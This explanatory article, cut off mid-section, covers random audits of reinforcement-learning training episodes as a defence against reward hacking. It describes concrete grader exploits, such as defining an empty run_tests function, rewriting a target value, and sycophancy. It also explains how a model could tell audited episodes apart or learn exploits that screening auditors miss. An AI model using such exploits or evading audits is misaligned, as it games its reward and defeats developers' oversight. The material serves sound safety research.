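# Random high-fidelity audits of training episodes as a defence against grader exploitation

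## What are random audits of training episodes, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A random audit of a training episode is a second, much more careful evaluation of work that an AI model produced during training and an automatic check has already scored. Audits are meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system that learns by trial and error collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Developers who use these audits check only a random fraction of the model's work, but penalize any cheating they find so heavily that cheating lowers the model's reward on average. They hope to get the effect of carefully evaluating all the work at a fraction of the cost.

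### Training with a cheap grader

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it in particular skills through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the score determines how the model's parameters change. Each scored attempt is an episode, and the score is the reward. For mathematics and code, the reward usually comes from a program that compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

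In outline, a training step begins with the model receiving a task, such as a programming problem, and writing several answers, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. A program scores each answer. An optimiser, the algorithm that changes the model's parameters, then makes the higher-scoring answers a little more likely and the lower-scoring ones a little less likely. These updates use only the scores, not the reasons an answer was good, so over many steps the model drifts toward whatever kind of answer earns reward.

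Every training episode needs a score, so scoring has to be fast and inexpensive. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 16 programming problems at a time, with 16 answers to each, so even one small update needed 256 scores. A full test suite or an expert reader would judge each answer better but cost much more. Training therefore relies on a cheap grader, such as a handful of unit tests (short programs that each check one behaviour of the code). An episode that the cheap grader accepts is called a pass.

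Code can pass tests without solving the task, either by handling only the inputs that appear in the tests or by interfering with the tests themselves. An exploit is an episode that the cheap grader accepts although the model did not do the task as intended. Papers also use the terms "hack" and "accepted error".

A grader exploit can be very simple, as in one of the two environments Li and colleagues used, a set of LeetCode programming exercises that Wong and colleagues had adapted. The grader calls a function named run_tests to check the model's solution. If the model's code defines its own function with that name, the grader runs that function instead of the real tests. Suppose the problem asks for the length of the longest stretch of identical letters in a string. An honest solution loops through the string and counts. An exploit returns 0 for every string and defines an empty run_tests,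 which raises no error and so produces a pass. Both pass and earn 3.5, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails the tests because of one mistake earns 0.5.

The other environment, Countdown-Code, gives the model some numbers and a target and asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches the target. The model writes the target into its own solution file, so it can replace the target with whatever value its expression has. Exploits also occur outside coding tasks. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe experiments by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The models often skipped the rule and listed the label of each example, which was all that the grader checked. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* presents a medical chat environment in which a model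 can earn reward through sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

An answer in the LeetCode environment can solve the problem correctly and also define its own run_tests. The real test suite accepts such an answer, so it is not an exploit under this definition, but rewarding it also rewards the habit that produces exploits. Li and colleagues count these answers separately, as carriers of the behaviour.

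### Why rewarded exploits spread

An exploit and an honest pass receive the same reward, so the reward does not favour the honest one. Moya and colleagues worked out what else determines which of them becomes more likely during training. They model training as a smooth climb in average reward under a fixed grader. The model gives a correct answer with probability G and an exploit with probability H. If a pass earns 1 and everything else 0, the average reward is G + H, however the total splits between the two.

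Their simplest example has one task and three possible answers: a correct one, an exploit and a failure, each with its own adjustable parameter. The ratio of exploits to correct answers then changes at the rate

d/dt ln(H/G) = (1 − G − H)(H − G).

With H at 0.3 and G at 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and exploits become more common relative to correct answers. If the two values are swapped, the reverse happens. Whichever way of passing is already more common is reinforced more often and becomes more common still.

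In a real network the answers share parameters, and the general formula has two parts. The first increases with the share of passes that are already exploits and never suppresses them. The second, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, measures whether the parameter changes that favour correct answers over failures also favour exploits over correct answers. If leakage is negative, learning the task suppresses exploits. Both parts change during training, so growth at one moment does not guarantee growth later.

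In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a small language model had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right final pair, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of training without audits, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the model was given the shortcut and had practised it beforehand, the experiment shows that training can amplify an exploit but doesn't measure how often models discover one unaided. In the LeetCode environment of Li and colleagues, exploits made up 24.2% of training episodes after 80 steps of unaudited training, and averaged 53.4% over the last ten of a further 40 steps.

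Besides individual tricks, a model may learn grader-tracking, a broader tendency to aim at whatever the grader rewards instead of at the task. There is reason to expect this when a model trains on thousands of tasks with many different graders, some of which have gaps. Aiming at the task earns the pass reward wherever the model can do the task. Aiming at the grader earns it there too, because doing the task satisfies the grader, and also wherever the model finds a gap. On reward alone, aiming at the grader is never worse and is sometimes better. The gaps differ from task to task, so no single trick works everywhere, but the habit of finding out what gets checked helps in all of them.

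One weakness of the argument is that working out what a grader checks takes skill and effort, and a model might learn only a few narrow tricks that disappear once someone repairs the affected graders. Moya and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which learned exploitation generalised to reward tampering or broader misbehaviour. Those experiments show that exploitation can spread beyond where it was learned, which is reason enough to want a training signal that separates honest passes from exploits, but they don't establish how often it spreads.

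### The proposal, step by step

Random audits add such a signal to ordinary training without replacing the cheap grader.

1. The model finishes an episode and the cheap grader scores it as usual. A pass earns a reward a, and an honest failure earns a smaller reward b.
2. If the episode passed, the training system makes a random draw. With probability p, the audit rate, the episode goes to an audit. Otherwise the reward a stands.
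3. The auditor evaluates the episode again with far greater care. Depending on the task this may mean a full test suite, a stronger AI model with ample time, or a human expert who reads the work line by line.
4. If the audit finds an exploit, the system replaces a with a much lower reward c. If it finds honest work, the model keeps a.
5. The optimiser updates the model on the rewards that result.

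An audit's quality depends on its detection rate d, the probability that it recognises an exploit, and its false-alarm rate f, the probability that it flags an honest pass as an exploit. Li and colleagues explicitly assume a reliable audit, in effect d = 1 and f = 0. The penalty must do more than cancel the reward from an exploit, because most exploits are not audited and keep the reward a, so it must grow as the chance of getting caught shrinks. In the LeetCode environment, where a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, Li and colleagues set c at −2.5 in their main runs.

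Auditing only passes saves money, since a failed episode has received no reward for an audit to take back. Li and colleagues set their audit budget as a fraction of the passes, so spending on audits falls if exploits, and with them the number of passes, decline. How much the saving matters depends on the task. In both of their environments the careful check was cheap enough to run on everything, and they restricted it to study the effect of a limited budget. They did not test settings where the audit is expensive or unreliable, which are the ones where developers would want the method most.

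The timing of the draw matters because training can teach a model to behave differently in different circumstances. Suppose a developer audits 60% of passes on problems from one website and none on problems from another, and that passes are split evenly between the two. The overall audit rate is 30%, but an exploit on the second site's problems earns reward every time, so training keeps reinforcing it there while suppressing exploits on the first site's problems. This can happen even if the model has no concept of an audit, as long as it can detect some feature of the episode that correlates with audits.

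If the system chooses which episodes to audit before they run, the model may be able to tell when it is being audited. Audited episodes might have a longer time limit, write extra log files, or load a reviewing tool that the model can find in its working directory. Choosing after the model has finished prevents it from detecting the decision in time to change its answer. The choice must also be random. If the system applies a fixed rule after each episode, such as "audit every answer longer than 500 lines", a model can still learn to escape audits by writing shorter exploits.

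Moya and colleagues reach the same requirement from statistics. Developers can estimate the effect of auditing everything from a sample of audits by giving more weight to audited exploits that were less likely to be selected. The method needs a known, positive selection probability for every accepted answer, and its guarantee doesn't cover answers that have no chance of being audited. The probabilities can differ, but very small ones produce very large weights, so a single update can be badly wrong even though the updates are right on average.

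### Where the idea comes from

The English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it must be to outweigh the profit of an offence. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* quotes Bentham and turns his principle into a training rule. The designer finds any method that detects forbidden actions with a probability above zero, and gives a negative reward inversely proportional to that probability on each detection. Any action that the agent knows to be forbidden then has a negative expected reward. The essay offers the rule as an answer to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's problem of overseeing an agent when the action alone does not show whether it was permissible.

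A separate line of work uses random checks to gather information rather than to deter. The article *Human in counterfactual loop*, from Arbital, a now defunct website about AI alignment and mathematics, describes a system that consults a human with a very small probability each time it is about to act. The rest of the time, it does what it predicts the human would have told it to do. Another Arbital article, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, gives the statistical reason for choosing the cases at random. Training data should resemble the cases a system will face, and a random subset of those cases, labelled by hand while the system runs, does so by construction.

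In language model training, developers can combine random audits with skewed reinforcement, which reserves the largest penalties for the kinds of misbehaviour that ordinary grading is most likely to miss. To find such misbehaviour, a developer randomly selects work that the normal process has approved and checks it again with perhaps a hundred times the usual effort. The developer can also recheck episodes from early in training once better tools exist. If an audit finds an exploit, a penalty alone may not be enough, because the exploit casts doubt on the other work that the normal process approved.

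Random audits can supplement schemes that combine several checks. Suppose a grader scores each episode, a monitor reads it, and the model answers a question about whether it cheated. When these checks disagree, developers know which episodes to investigate. When they all report a clean episode, the model may still have found a way past every check, and developers can't ordinarily tell this apart from a truly clean episode. Occasional, resource-intensive audits of a few randomly chosen episodes that passed every check guard against this.

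Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI control also ration trusted audits. Li and colleagues describe work by Greenblatt and colleagues that uses a limited number of audits to check the most suspicious outputs of a deployed model. Audits of training episodes serve a different purpose, because their verdicts change the model. In the autumn of 2026, Moya and colleagues and Li and colleagues tried partial audits during the training of language models.

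### Why the training record is not enough

Developers need audits because they can't rely on the data that training already produces to reveal exploits. Moya and colleagues prove that no method restricted to this data can guarantee to detect exploits, identify them, or reduce them without harming correct answers. The data includes every task, answer and reward, the model's parameters at each step, and everything that can be computed from these. The result therefore covers methods that look for sudden jumps in reward or odd patterns in the updates.

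The proof that exploits cannot be reliably detected from the training record alone compares two cases. In both, a task has two programs, A and B, that pass the grader used in training. In the first case both programs are correct, and in the second A is correct but B is an exploit. Suppose the same training is run in each case, with the same initial parameters and random choices. The model receives the same first task and writes the same answer. The grader returns the same reward, because the reward depends only on the answer and the grader, not on whether the answer is actually correct. The optimiser therefore makes the same update, and the same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two training records are identical. An alarm computed from the record must go off in both cases or in neither, so it either gives a false alarm in the first case or misses the exploit in the second. A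 monitor that uses randomness cannot distinguish the cases either, since its probability of raising the alarm is the same in both.

Developers who know that exploits exist may still be unable to tell which passes are exploits. Suppose that in one version A is correct and B is the exploit, and in the other B is correct and A is the exploit. The records are again identical and both versions contain exploits, so neither the records nor the knowledge that exploits exist helps a monitor choose between them. Any label for B that is right in one version is wrong in the other. The monitor's probabilities of error in the two versions therefore add up to one, so at least one of them is a half or more, and in the worst case the monitor does no better than a coin toss.

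The mirror images also rule out what Moya and colleagues call selective control, a correction to training that makes exploits less likely without making correct answers less likely. This is a weaker goal than labelling individual answers. But a correction that depends only on the record changes the model in the same way under both versions. It would have to make B less likely without making A less likely under one version and do the reverse under the other, and no single change can do both.

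This last result covers regularisation, a popular family of remedies that penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues give a case in which the penalty makes exploits more likely, because training has already made the model favour the correct answer more strongly than the earlier version did and the penalty pulls it back toward that version.

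These are worst-case results, and how far they apply depends on how much one already knows about the task. The proofs allow every labelling of the passes that agrees with the grader, including ones no programmer would consider. Anyone who reads the LeetCode exploit and finds an empty run_tests above a function that always returns 0 knows which label is right. Moya and colleagues accept that knowledge of what a task requires can rule out the troublesome labellings, and that a monitor may succeed on a particular task. Such a monitor would rely on an understanding of the task that the record does not contain. The results do count strongly against the hope that more data from the same grader, or a cleverer analysis of it, will eventually expose the exploits. In a more general study of faulty rewards in 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning fares poorly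 when the reward is corrupt, even under strong simplifying assumptions, and they examined richer data as one way around the problem.

An audit supplies outside information directly. One reliable audit of program B rules out every version of the truth that disagrees with its verdict, which solves the A-and-B puzzle. Real training produces far too many different answers to audit each one, so the method depends on corrections for audited exploits carrying over to unaudited ones through shared parameters. Moya and colleagues show that partial coverage can be enough if the corrections for audited and unaudited exploits point in broadly the same direction and the push against exploits is stronger than the routine grader's pressure toward them. Penalizing the exploits that get caught may also push the model toward evasion, a risk that *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* raises for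 training against monitors in general.

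## How often must episodes be audited, and how large must the penalty be?

The penalty needed to make exploitation unprofitable depends on the rewards a, b and c, the audit rate p, the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f, and the probability s that an honest attempt passes the low-fidelity grader.

### The break-even penalty

An exploit earns a unless an audit catches it, which happens with probability pd and lowers its reward to c. On average it earns

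a − pd(a − c).

An honest attempt fails with probability 1 − s and then earns b. If it passes it earns a, except that with probability pf an audit wrongly condemns it and its reward drops to c. On average honest work earns

sa + (1 − s)b − pfs(a − c).

Subtracting one from the other, exploiting earns less than honest work only if

a − c > (1 − s)(a − b) / (p(d − fs)).

The right-hand side is the break-even penalty. Its numerator is the average extra reward from exploiting, before any penalty. A pass is worth a − b more than a failure, and honest work fails in a fraction 1 − s of attempts, so a model that solves a task every time gains nothing by exploiting it. The denominator is the difference between how often the penalty lands on an exploit, pd, and on an honest attempt, pfs. If d is no greater than fs, no penalty works, because raising it reduces the expected reward for honest work at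 least as much as for exploiting.

Suppose a = 1, b = 0, the audit rate is 5%, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. If the model solves a task honestly 20% of the time, the gap must exceed 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.796), or about 20, so a caught exploit has to score below about −19. If the model solves the task honestly 90% of the time, the gap must exceed only about 2.6. The table gives the break-even gap for other cases with the same rewards and auditor.

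| Honest success rate s | 1% of passes audited | 5% audited | 20% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 125 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 101 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 13 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 2.6 | 0.64 |

Hard tasks need the heaviest penalties. The right penalty is difficult to set because a developer rarely knows s for a given task. The low-fidelity grader's pass rate includes both honest passes and exploits, and s changes as the model improves.

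The formula also compares only two fixed habits, always exploiting and always working honestly. A model can combine them by trying the task honestly first and exploiting only if its own tests show that the attempt has failed. At that point honest work is worth b for certain, so exploiting is worse only if the gap exceeds (a − b)/(pd). In the example that is 25, even on a task where the model usually succeeds. A coding agent that can run its own tests can do this, so the 2.6 in the table is too low for it. In the example, 25 is also the largest break-even gap for any s, provided d is greater than f. A developer who sets the gap above (a − b)/(pd) on every task therefore covers both problems without having to estimate s.

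### Why the penalty cannot simply be enormous

False alarms prevent a developer from setting a very large gap and auditing almost nothing. An honest pass earns a − pf(a − c) on average, which is less than an honest failure earns once the gap, a − c, exceeds (a − b)/(pf). Training would then push the model away from passing, honestly or otherwise. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a study of people who game automated classifiers under threat of audit, finds that false positives create what it calls an over-penalization trap.

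In the example the upper limit is 1 / (0.05 × 0.02), or 1,000, and the lower limit is 25, so the developer has a wide range to choose from. The ratio of the two limits is d/f, here 40. Auditing more often lowers both limits by the same factor, so only a better auditor raises the ratio. At the same 5% audit rate, an auditor that catches half of all exploits and condemns a fifth of honest passes leaves a range of 40 to 100, and an honest pass loses most of its value well before the gap reaches 100.

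The lower limit depends on d, the share of exploits that an audit catches. Developers cannot measure d from their audit results, because an exploit that the audit misses looks like an honest pass. Suppose a developer believes that audits catch 50% of exploits, but they catch only 5% of one kind. At a 5% audit rate the developer sets the gap at 40, when deterring that kind would take 400. With a gap of 40, that kind of exploit still earns 0.9 on average, against 0 for an honest failure. A high average detection rate is not enough, because training will favour any kind of exploit that still earns more than an honest failure, so the condition has to hold for each kind separately. Detection can also fall over time as models improve.

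### The reflected penalty

In their main runs, Li and colleagues gave a caught exploit the reward c = 2b − a, which is as far below the failure reward b as the pass reward a is above it. They chose this penalty for its effect on a group of answers within a training step, and it does not depend on how often audits happen. A caught exploit always earns 2(a − b) less than an uncaught one. If a pass is audited with probability p and an audit catches an exploit with probability d, an exploit earns a − 2pd(a − b) on average, which is less than b only if pd exceeds one half. Even a perfect auditor would have to check more than half of all passes at random, and one that catches 80% of exploits would have to check more than 62.5%.

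Li and colleagues audited about a third of passes in the LeetCode environment, where a pass earns 3.5 and an honest failure 0.5. A caught exploit loses 6, so if the audits were random, an exploit would earn 3.5 − 0.33 × 6 = 1.52 on average, about three times as much as an honest failure. An honest attempt would earn more than that only on problems the model solves more than 34% of the time. In Countdown-Code they audited 28% of passes, where random audits would give a threshold of 44%. Their method concentrates audits on particular groups of answers, so the average audit rate is not enough to judge whether it works.

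With random audits, the remedy is to raise the penalty as the audit rate falls. One way is inverse-propensity weighting, which divides the correction on each audited exploit by the probability p of auditing it. If an uncaught exploit earns a, the developer wants exploits to earn b on average, and the auditor is perfect, a caught exploit must receive a + (b − a)/p. In Countdown-Code with a 28% audit rate, that is −2.37, compared with −0.8 under the reflected penalty. The break-even formula also gives −2.37 for a task the model never solves honestly. Li and colleagues used a harsher version that aimed for an average of −0.8, so a caught exploit received −5.94.

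### The economics of rare and heavy punishment

After Bentham, economists mostly neglected the trade-off between the chance of punishment and its severity until Becker (1968) published *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the offence equally attractive.

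Raising the probability of conviction costs the state more than raising the fine, because catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. If offenders are risk-neutral, society therefore does best by lowering the probability of conviction toward zero and raising the fine to match. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that the best fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection when that chance is fixed, and that the best fine is the offender's entire wealth when the state can choose both.

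Enforcement in practice can fall far short of break-even, as it did with American taxes. Polinsky and Shavell report that in 1995 the authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns and that the usual civil penalty was 20% of the underpayment. A taxpayer who underpaid by a dollar could expect to pay back about two cents. At that audit rate, a caught evader would have to pay about $59 for each dollar underpaid to remove the profit from evasion.

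Few economists think maximal fines are right in practice. Becker pointed out that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high, in which case a heavier fine, meant to make up for a low probability of punishment, lowers that probability further. Polinsky and Shavell list further reasons. Risk-averse people suffer from facing a small chance of ruin, which is a social cost. Offenders who face severe sanctions may put more effort into avoiding detection. Maximal fines can also weaken marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose the lesser of two offences. If petty theft already carries the maximum sentence, a thief risks no heavier sentence by committing a worse crime.

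Becker also argued that Bentham's principle that less certain punishments should be more severe holds when the probability of punishment is given and the state chooses only the severity. When the state chooses both, the best probability and severity often rise together, because more harmful offences justify both more policing and heavier sentences. A developer with a fixed audit budget chooses only the severity, but one who can move audits between tasks chooses both, and would do well to audit the tasks with the most damaging exploits more often and punish those exploits more heavily.

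The jury problem also arises in training when the auditor is a person, or a model that knows the consequences of its verdict. A reviewer who knows that "exploit" means a reward of −19 may hesitate to flag a borderline case that they would have flagged at −1. If so, d falls as the penalty rises, and the break-even gap grows as the developer tries to reach it. Developers can prevent this by not telling the auditor the size of the penalty. Marginal deterrence also applies to training. If defining an empty run_tests and corrupting the whole grading system both earn c, the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the smaller exploit.

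### Certainty and severity

In Becker's simplest case, the probability and severity of punishment are interchangeable, but for human offenders they appear not to be. Criminologist Daniel Nagin's chapter *Deterrence* concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people, rather than the severity of the punishment. The chapter covers research since the 1960s, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. A review published by NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

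Becker's theory can explain this pattern if offenders prefer risk. Such offenders are deterred less by a rare large fine than by a frequent small one with the same average, so the argument for a near-zero probability of conviction fails. The US Office of Justice Programs attributes the weak effect of harsher sentences partly to criminals knowing little about the sanctions for specific crimes. Studies may also understate the effect of severity because they estimate it separately, when in theory severity matters only in proportion to the chance of being caught. Polinsky and Shavell put the likelihood of arrest at 13.8% for burglary and about 0.3% for drunk driving. At odds like these, even a much longer sentence changes the average punishment only slightly.

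On several points, a model in training is closer to Becker's risk-neutral offender than to a real one. It needs no knowledge of the penalty schedule, because the optimiser applies each penalty directly to the parameters. The penalty arrives in the same update as the reward for the offence, so there is no delay. And a model has no taste for gambling that would make a rare heavy penalty count for less than its average. Li and colleagues prove something close to risk neutrality for one common form of training, in which each answer's reward is measured relative to the average of its group. In that setting, audits affect the expected update only through the product of two quantities, the probability of auditing each exploit and the change in reward when the audit catches it. Halving one and doubling the other leaves the expected update unchanged.

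The analogy fails in three places. First, a model in reinforcement learning learns only from penalties it receives, whereas a state can deter people with a threat it never carries out. When the audited LeetCode training began, each update contained roughly 62 exploits. Auditing 5% of episodes with 80% detection would catch two or three of them. Auditing 0.1% would catch one about every 20 updates, and in between, every exploit would earn the full reward and become more likely.

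Becker, who was concerned with fairness between offenders, measured this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the punishment by its mean. This ratio is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of punishment. It is 4.9 for the 4% chance of being caught in the first case and 35 for the 0.08% chance in the second. Penalties with the same average can therefore differ greatly in noise. A training run is short enough for that noise to matter, so the certainty of punishment matters for models as it does for people, though for a different reason.

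Second, a fine of $59 costs the offender 59 times as much as a fine of $1, but many training methods rescale or clip a reward's effect on the parameters, so a penalty of −59 may have barely more effect than a much smaller one. This limits penalties much as an offender's wealth limits fines in the economic theory, except that the developer's own software imposes the limit.

Third, in the economic theory, deterrence depends on what people know about the odds of an audit. People who cannot observe the audit rate respond to their estimate of it, and in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* deterrence weakens when that estimate is too low. Ordinary reinforcement does not require any such belief. But a capable model may also reason about its situation while it works, and if it concludes that nobody checks a certain kind of task, it may exploit the grader on those tasks even if training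 has punished exploits on others.

### When auditing is itself a choice

In Becker's model, the state commits to a fixed probability of detection. Real police officers decide each day whether to patrol, and they have less reason to do so when crime is rare. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) modelled crime as a game between offenders and police. In its equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, a heavier penalty changes how often the police inspect but not the crime rate. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reached the same result in two further versions of the game.

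If offenders sometimes offend and sometimes don't, they must be indifferent between the two. The inspection rate must therefore be high enough that the chance of being caught times the penalty equals the gain from offending. The police must also be indifferent between inspecting and staying in the station, so offences must be just common enough for an inspection to be worth the effort. The penalty appears only in the offenders' condition, so doubling it halves the inspection rate and leaves the crime rate unchanged.

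Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this game to language models. In their model a solver produces an answer and an auditor chooses whether to send it for a thorough check. The solver earns r_A for an answer that an audit clears or that nobody audits, and r_M for one that an audit condemns. It also gains an extra amount Ω from misbehaving, which stands for whatever pull toward bad answers ordinary training has left in it. The auditor earns r_catch for each catch, pays r_audit for each audit, and loses r_fp whenever it audits an honest answer. In equilibrium

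share of honest answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp),

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

Suppose the auditor gains 8 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses another 2 for disturbing an honest answer. Then 70% of answers are honest. If Ω is 1 and the solver's penalty gap is 10, the auditor checks 10% of answers. If the developer raises the gap to 20, the auditor checks only 5%, and the honest share stays at 70%. To raise the honest share, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. For example, raising the reward for a catch to 18 increases the honest share to 85%.

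Agarwal and colleagues do not expect training to settle at this equilibrium, because it is not generally stable. The two models may circle it instead. A stiff penalty makes the solver honest, so the auditor finds nothing and stops auditing, and then misbehaviour is rewarded again. They therefore propose a controller that keeps changing the rewards to try to hold the models near the state developers want, with an honest solver and few audits.

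One experiment used two copies of a seven-billion-parameter coding model, a solver and an auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a single test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor nearly stopped writing tests. Partway through training it was silent 99.7% of the time, and at the end wrong programs still made up 59.8% of the solver's responses, counting refusals as responses. With an adaptive controller, which chose among eight sets of rewards based on results on held-out problems, the share of wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%.

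Agarwal and colleagues use the theory to explain the collapse, saying that the auditor lost its incentive to inspect once correct solutions became common. The rewards they set may also have contributed. A silent auditor earned 0.05 when the program was correct and lost nothing when it was wrong, whereas an auditor that wrote a test lost 0.15 if the test missed a bug and 2 if the test was invalid. An auditor that is not very good at finding bugs therefore does better by staying silent, even against a solver that is wrong more than half the time. The run shows that an auditor trained under fixed rewards can stop auditing, but it is weaker evidence that the solver's improvement made it stop.

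The adaptive controller's gain also came largely from the solver declining to answer. On 400 problems from a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver gave wrong programs 56.75% of the time, against 84% for a baseline with simple right-or-wrong rewards, but it solved fewer problems overall. Its refusals were well chosen, since 99% of its answers failed when Agarwal and colleagues forced it to attempt the problems it would have declined. They trained each variant only once. The errors were mostly honest mistakes by a small model, so the results are much more relevant to the auditor's incentives than to grader exploits.

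Experiments with people partly support the inspection game. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders also responded to it more than the equilibrium allows. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which revises Tsebelis's game based largely on British studies, likewise finds that severity may affect offending, though less reliably than crime prevention that rewards law-abiding people. So the claim that penalties have no effect on offending looks too strong, even where inspectors can choose how often to inspect.

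### Fixing the audit rate in advance

Random audits of training episodes avoid most of this problem, because no inspector decides whether to look. A program draws a random number after each pass, and it goes on auditing 5% of passes however honest the model becomes. This makes the auditing side what economists call a Stackelberg leader, a party that commits first, knowing that the others will respond. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) proves that if the auditing side sets its policy in advance, a larger penalty or a lower audit cost can only improve its own outcome and total welfare, even when the audited parties settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditing side. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* shows that a committed audit that people can observe deters gaming once the audit probability times the penalty reaches the gain from gaming, which is the break-even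 condition with a perfect auditor.

A developer who wants honest work should set the audit rate rather than leave it to an auditor whose reward depends on finding exploits. An inspector who is paid per catch has no interest in preventing all offences. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* analyses an inspector who moves first and still finds counter-intuitive effects, including the one in its title.

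A fixed audit rate doesn't guarantee that audits are done well. A human reviewer who has opened 300 episodes and found nothing will probably read the next one less carefully, and a trained auditor may learn to approve everything. The detection rate then falls while the audit rate stays at 5%, and the break-even gap rises in proportion. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional staged violations can keep a monitor honest. A developer could similarly slip known exploits into the audit queue. This would keep reviewers alert and provide an estimate of d, which ordinary audit results can't, at least for the kinds of exploit the developer knows how to stage.

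The audit rate will hold only as long as its budget does. Becker noticed a steady political pressure to keep police spending low and compensate with harsh sentences, because the savings are visible and the average punishment looks unchanged. A company whose audits have found nothing for months will face the same pressure, since in theory it can always offset a lower audit rate with a larger penalty.

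Agarwal and colleagues also propose, but did not test, a protocol in which an auditor model screens every answer and sends suspicious ones to a more expensive judge. The judge also receives each unflagged answer with a small fixed probability ρ. The system makes this random choice after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, and hides it from the solver and the auditor. Random review can therefore expose the solver's errors even if the auditor never flags anything, and both models can lose reward for a miss that it exposes.

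Screening can greatly reduce the penalty that deterrence requires. Suppose the auditor flags 60% of exploits, the judge reviews every flagged answer and a random 5% of the rest, and the judge recognises 80% of the exploits it reviews. An exploit then reaches the judge 62% of the time. With a = 1 and b = 0, a gap of about 2 is enough to make an exploit earn less than an honest failure on average, compared with 25 for random review alone. But the solver is training against the auditor. If it learns exploits that the auditor never flags, their chance of reaching the judge drops to 5%, and at a gap of 2 such an exploit earns 0.92 on average. Agarwal and colleagues warn that these rates can drift as the models adapt, so a developer who wants the penalty to keep deterring exploits would set it for random review alone.

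## What does a penalty do to the policy in an actual training step?

The break-even penalty is set so that exploiting earns less reward on average than honest work. But a training step works from the rewards of several answers to the same task. It turns those rewards into advantages and uses them to change the policy, meaning the probabilities of the model's various answers. A penalty that makes exploits earn less on average can therefore still leave the policy moving toward them.

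### From rewards to updates

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that Li and colleagues used in their experiments. The model writes a group of K answers to one task, and each receives a reward. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For every answer there is a direction in which the parameters could move to make that answer more likely. The update adds these directions together, each multiplied by its answer's advantage, so answers that scored above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely.

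In Countdown-Code, a pass earns 1.2 and a failure 0.2. If a group of eight answers contains four unaudited exploits and four failures, the average reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.53, so each exploit has an advantage of +0.94 and each failure −0.94. If only one of the eight is an exploit, its advantage is +2.47 and each failure's is −0.35. An exploit gains most when few other answers pass, which is why Li and colleagues audit the groups with the fewest passes first. If all eight answers are exploits, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the policy.

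The last case also limits what an audit can do. If an audit catches all eight exploits, they all receive the same low reward c, so every advantage is still 0. GRPO can only move the policy from some answers in a group toward others.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analyse the case where every answer is either right or wrong. Subtracting the group's average reward keeps the update pointing, on average, in the direction that raises average reward. Dividing by σ, the group's standard deviation, changes the objective because it strengthens the updates from lopsided groups relative to evenly split ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that a group that splits seven to one has a tiny standard deviation, so the division inflates its advantages. Under Bay and Yearick's formulas, the update from a group of eight that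 splits seven to one is 66% as strong as the update from an even split, compared with 44% without the division.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this effect a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard tasks tend to produce lopsided groups. Its proposed variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division and uses the centred advantage r_i − r̄. The division affects ordinary learning as well as audits. Bay and Yearick calculated from the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that it raises the share of the training signal going to extreme problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

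### When average reward does govern the update

The intuition behind the break-even penalty is sound when advantages are centred. The near risk neutrality that Li and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 then holds, so on average only the probability of auditing each exploit multiplied by the resulting change in reward matters.

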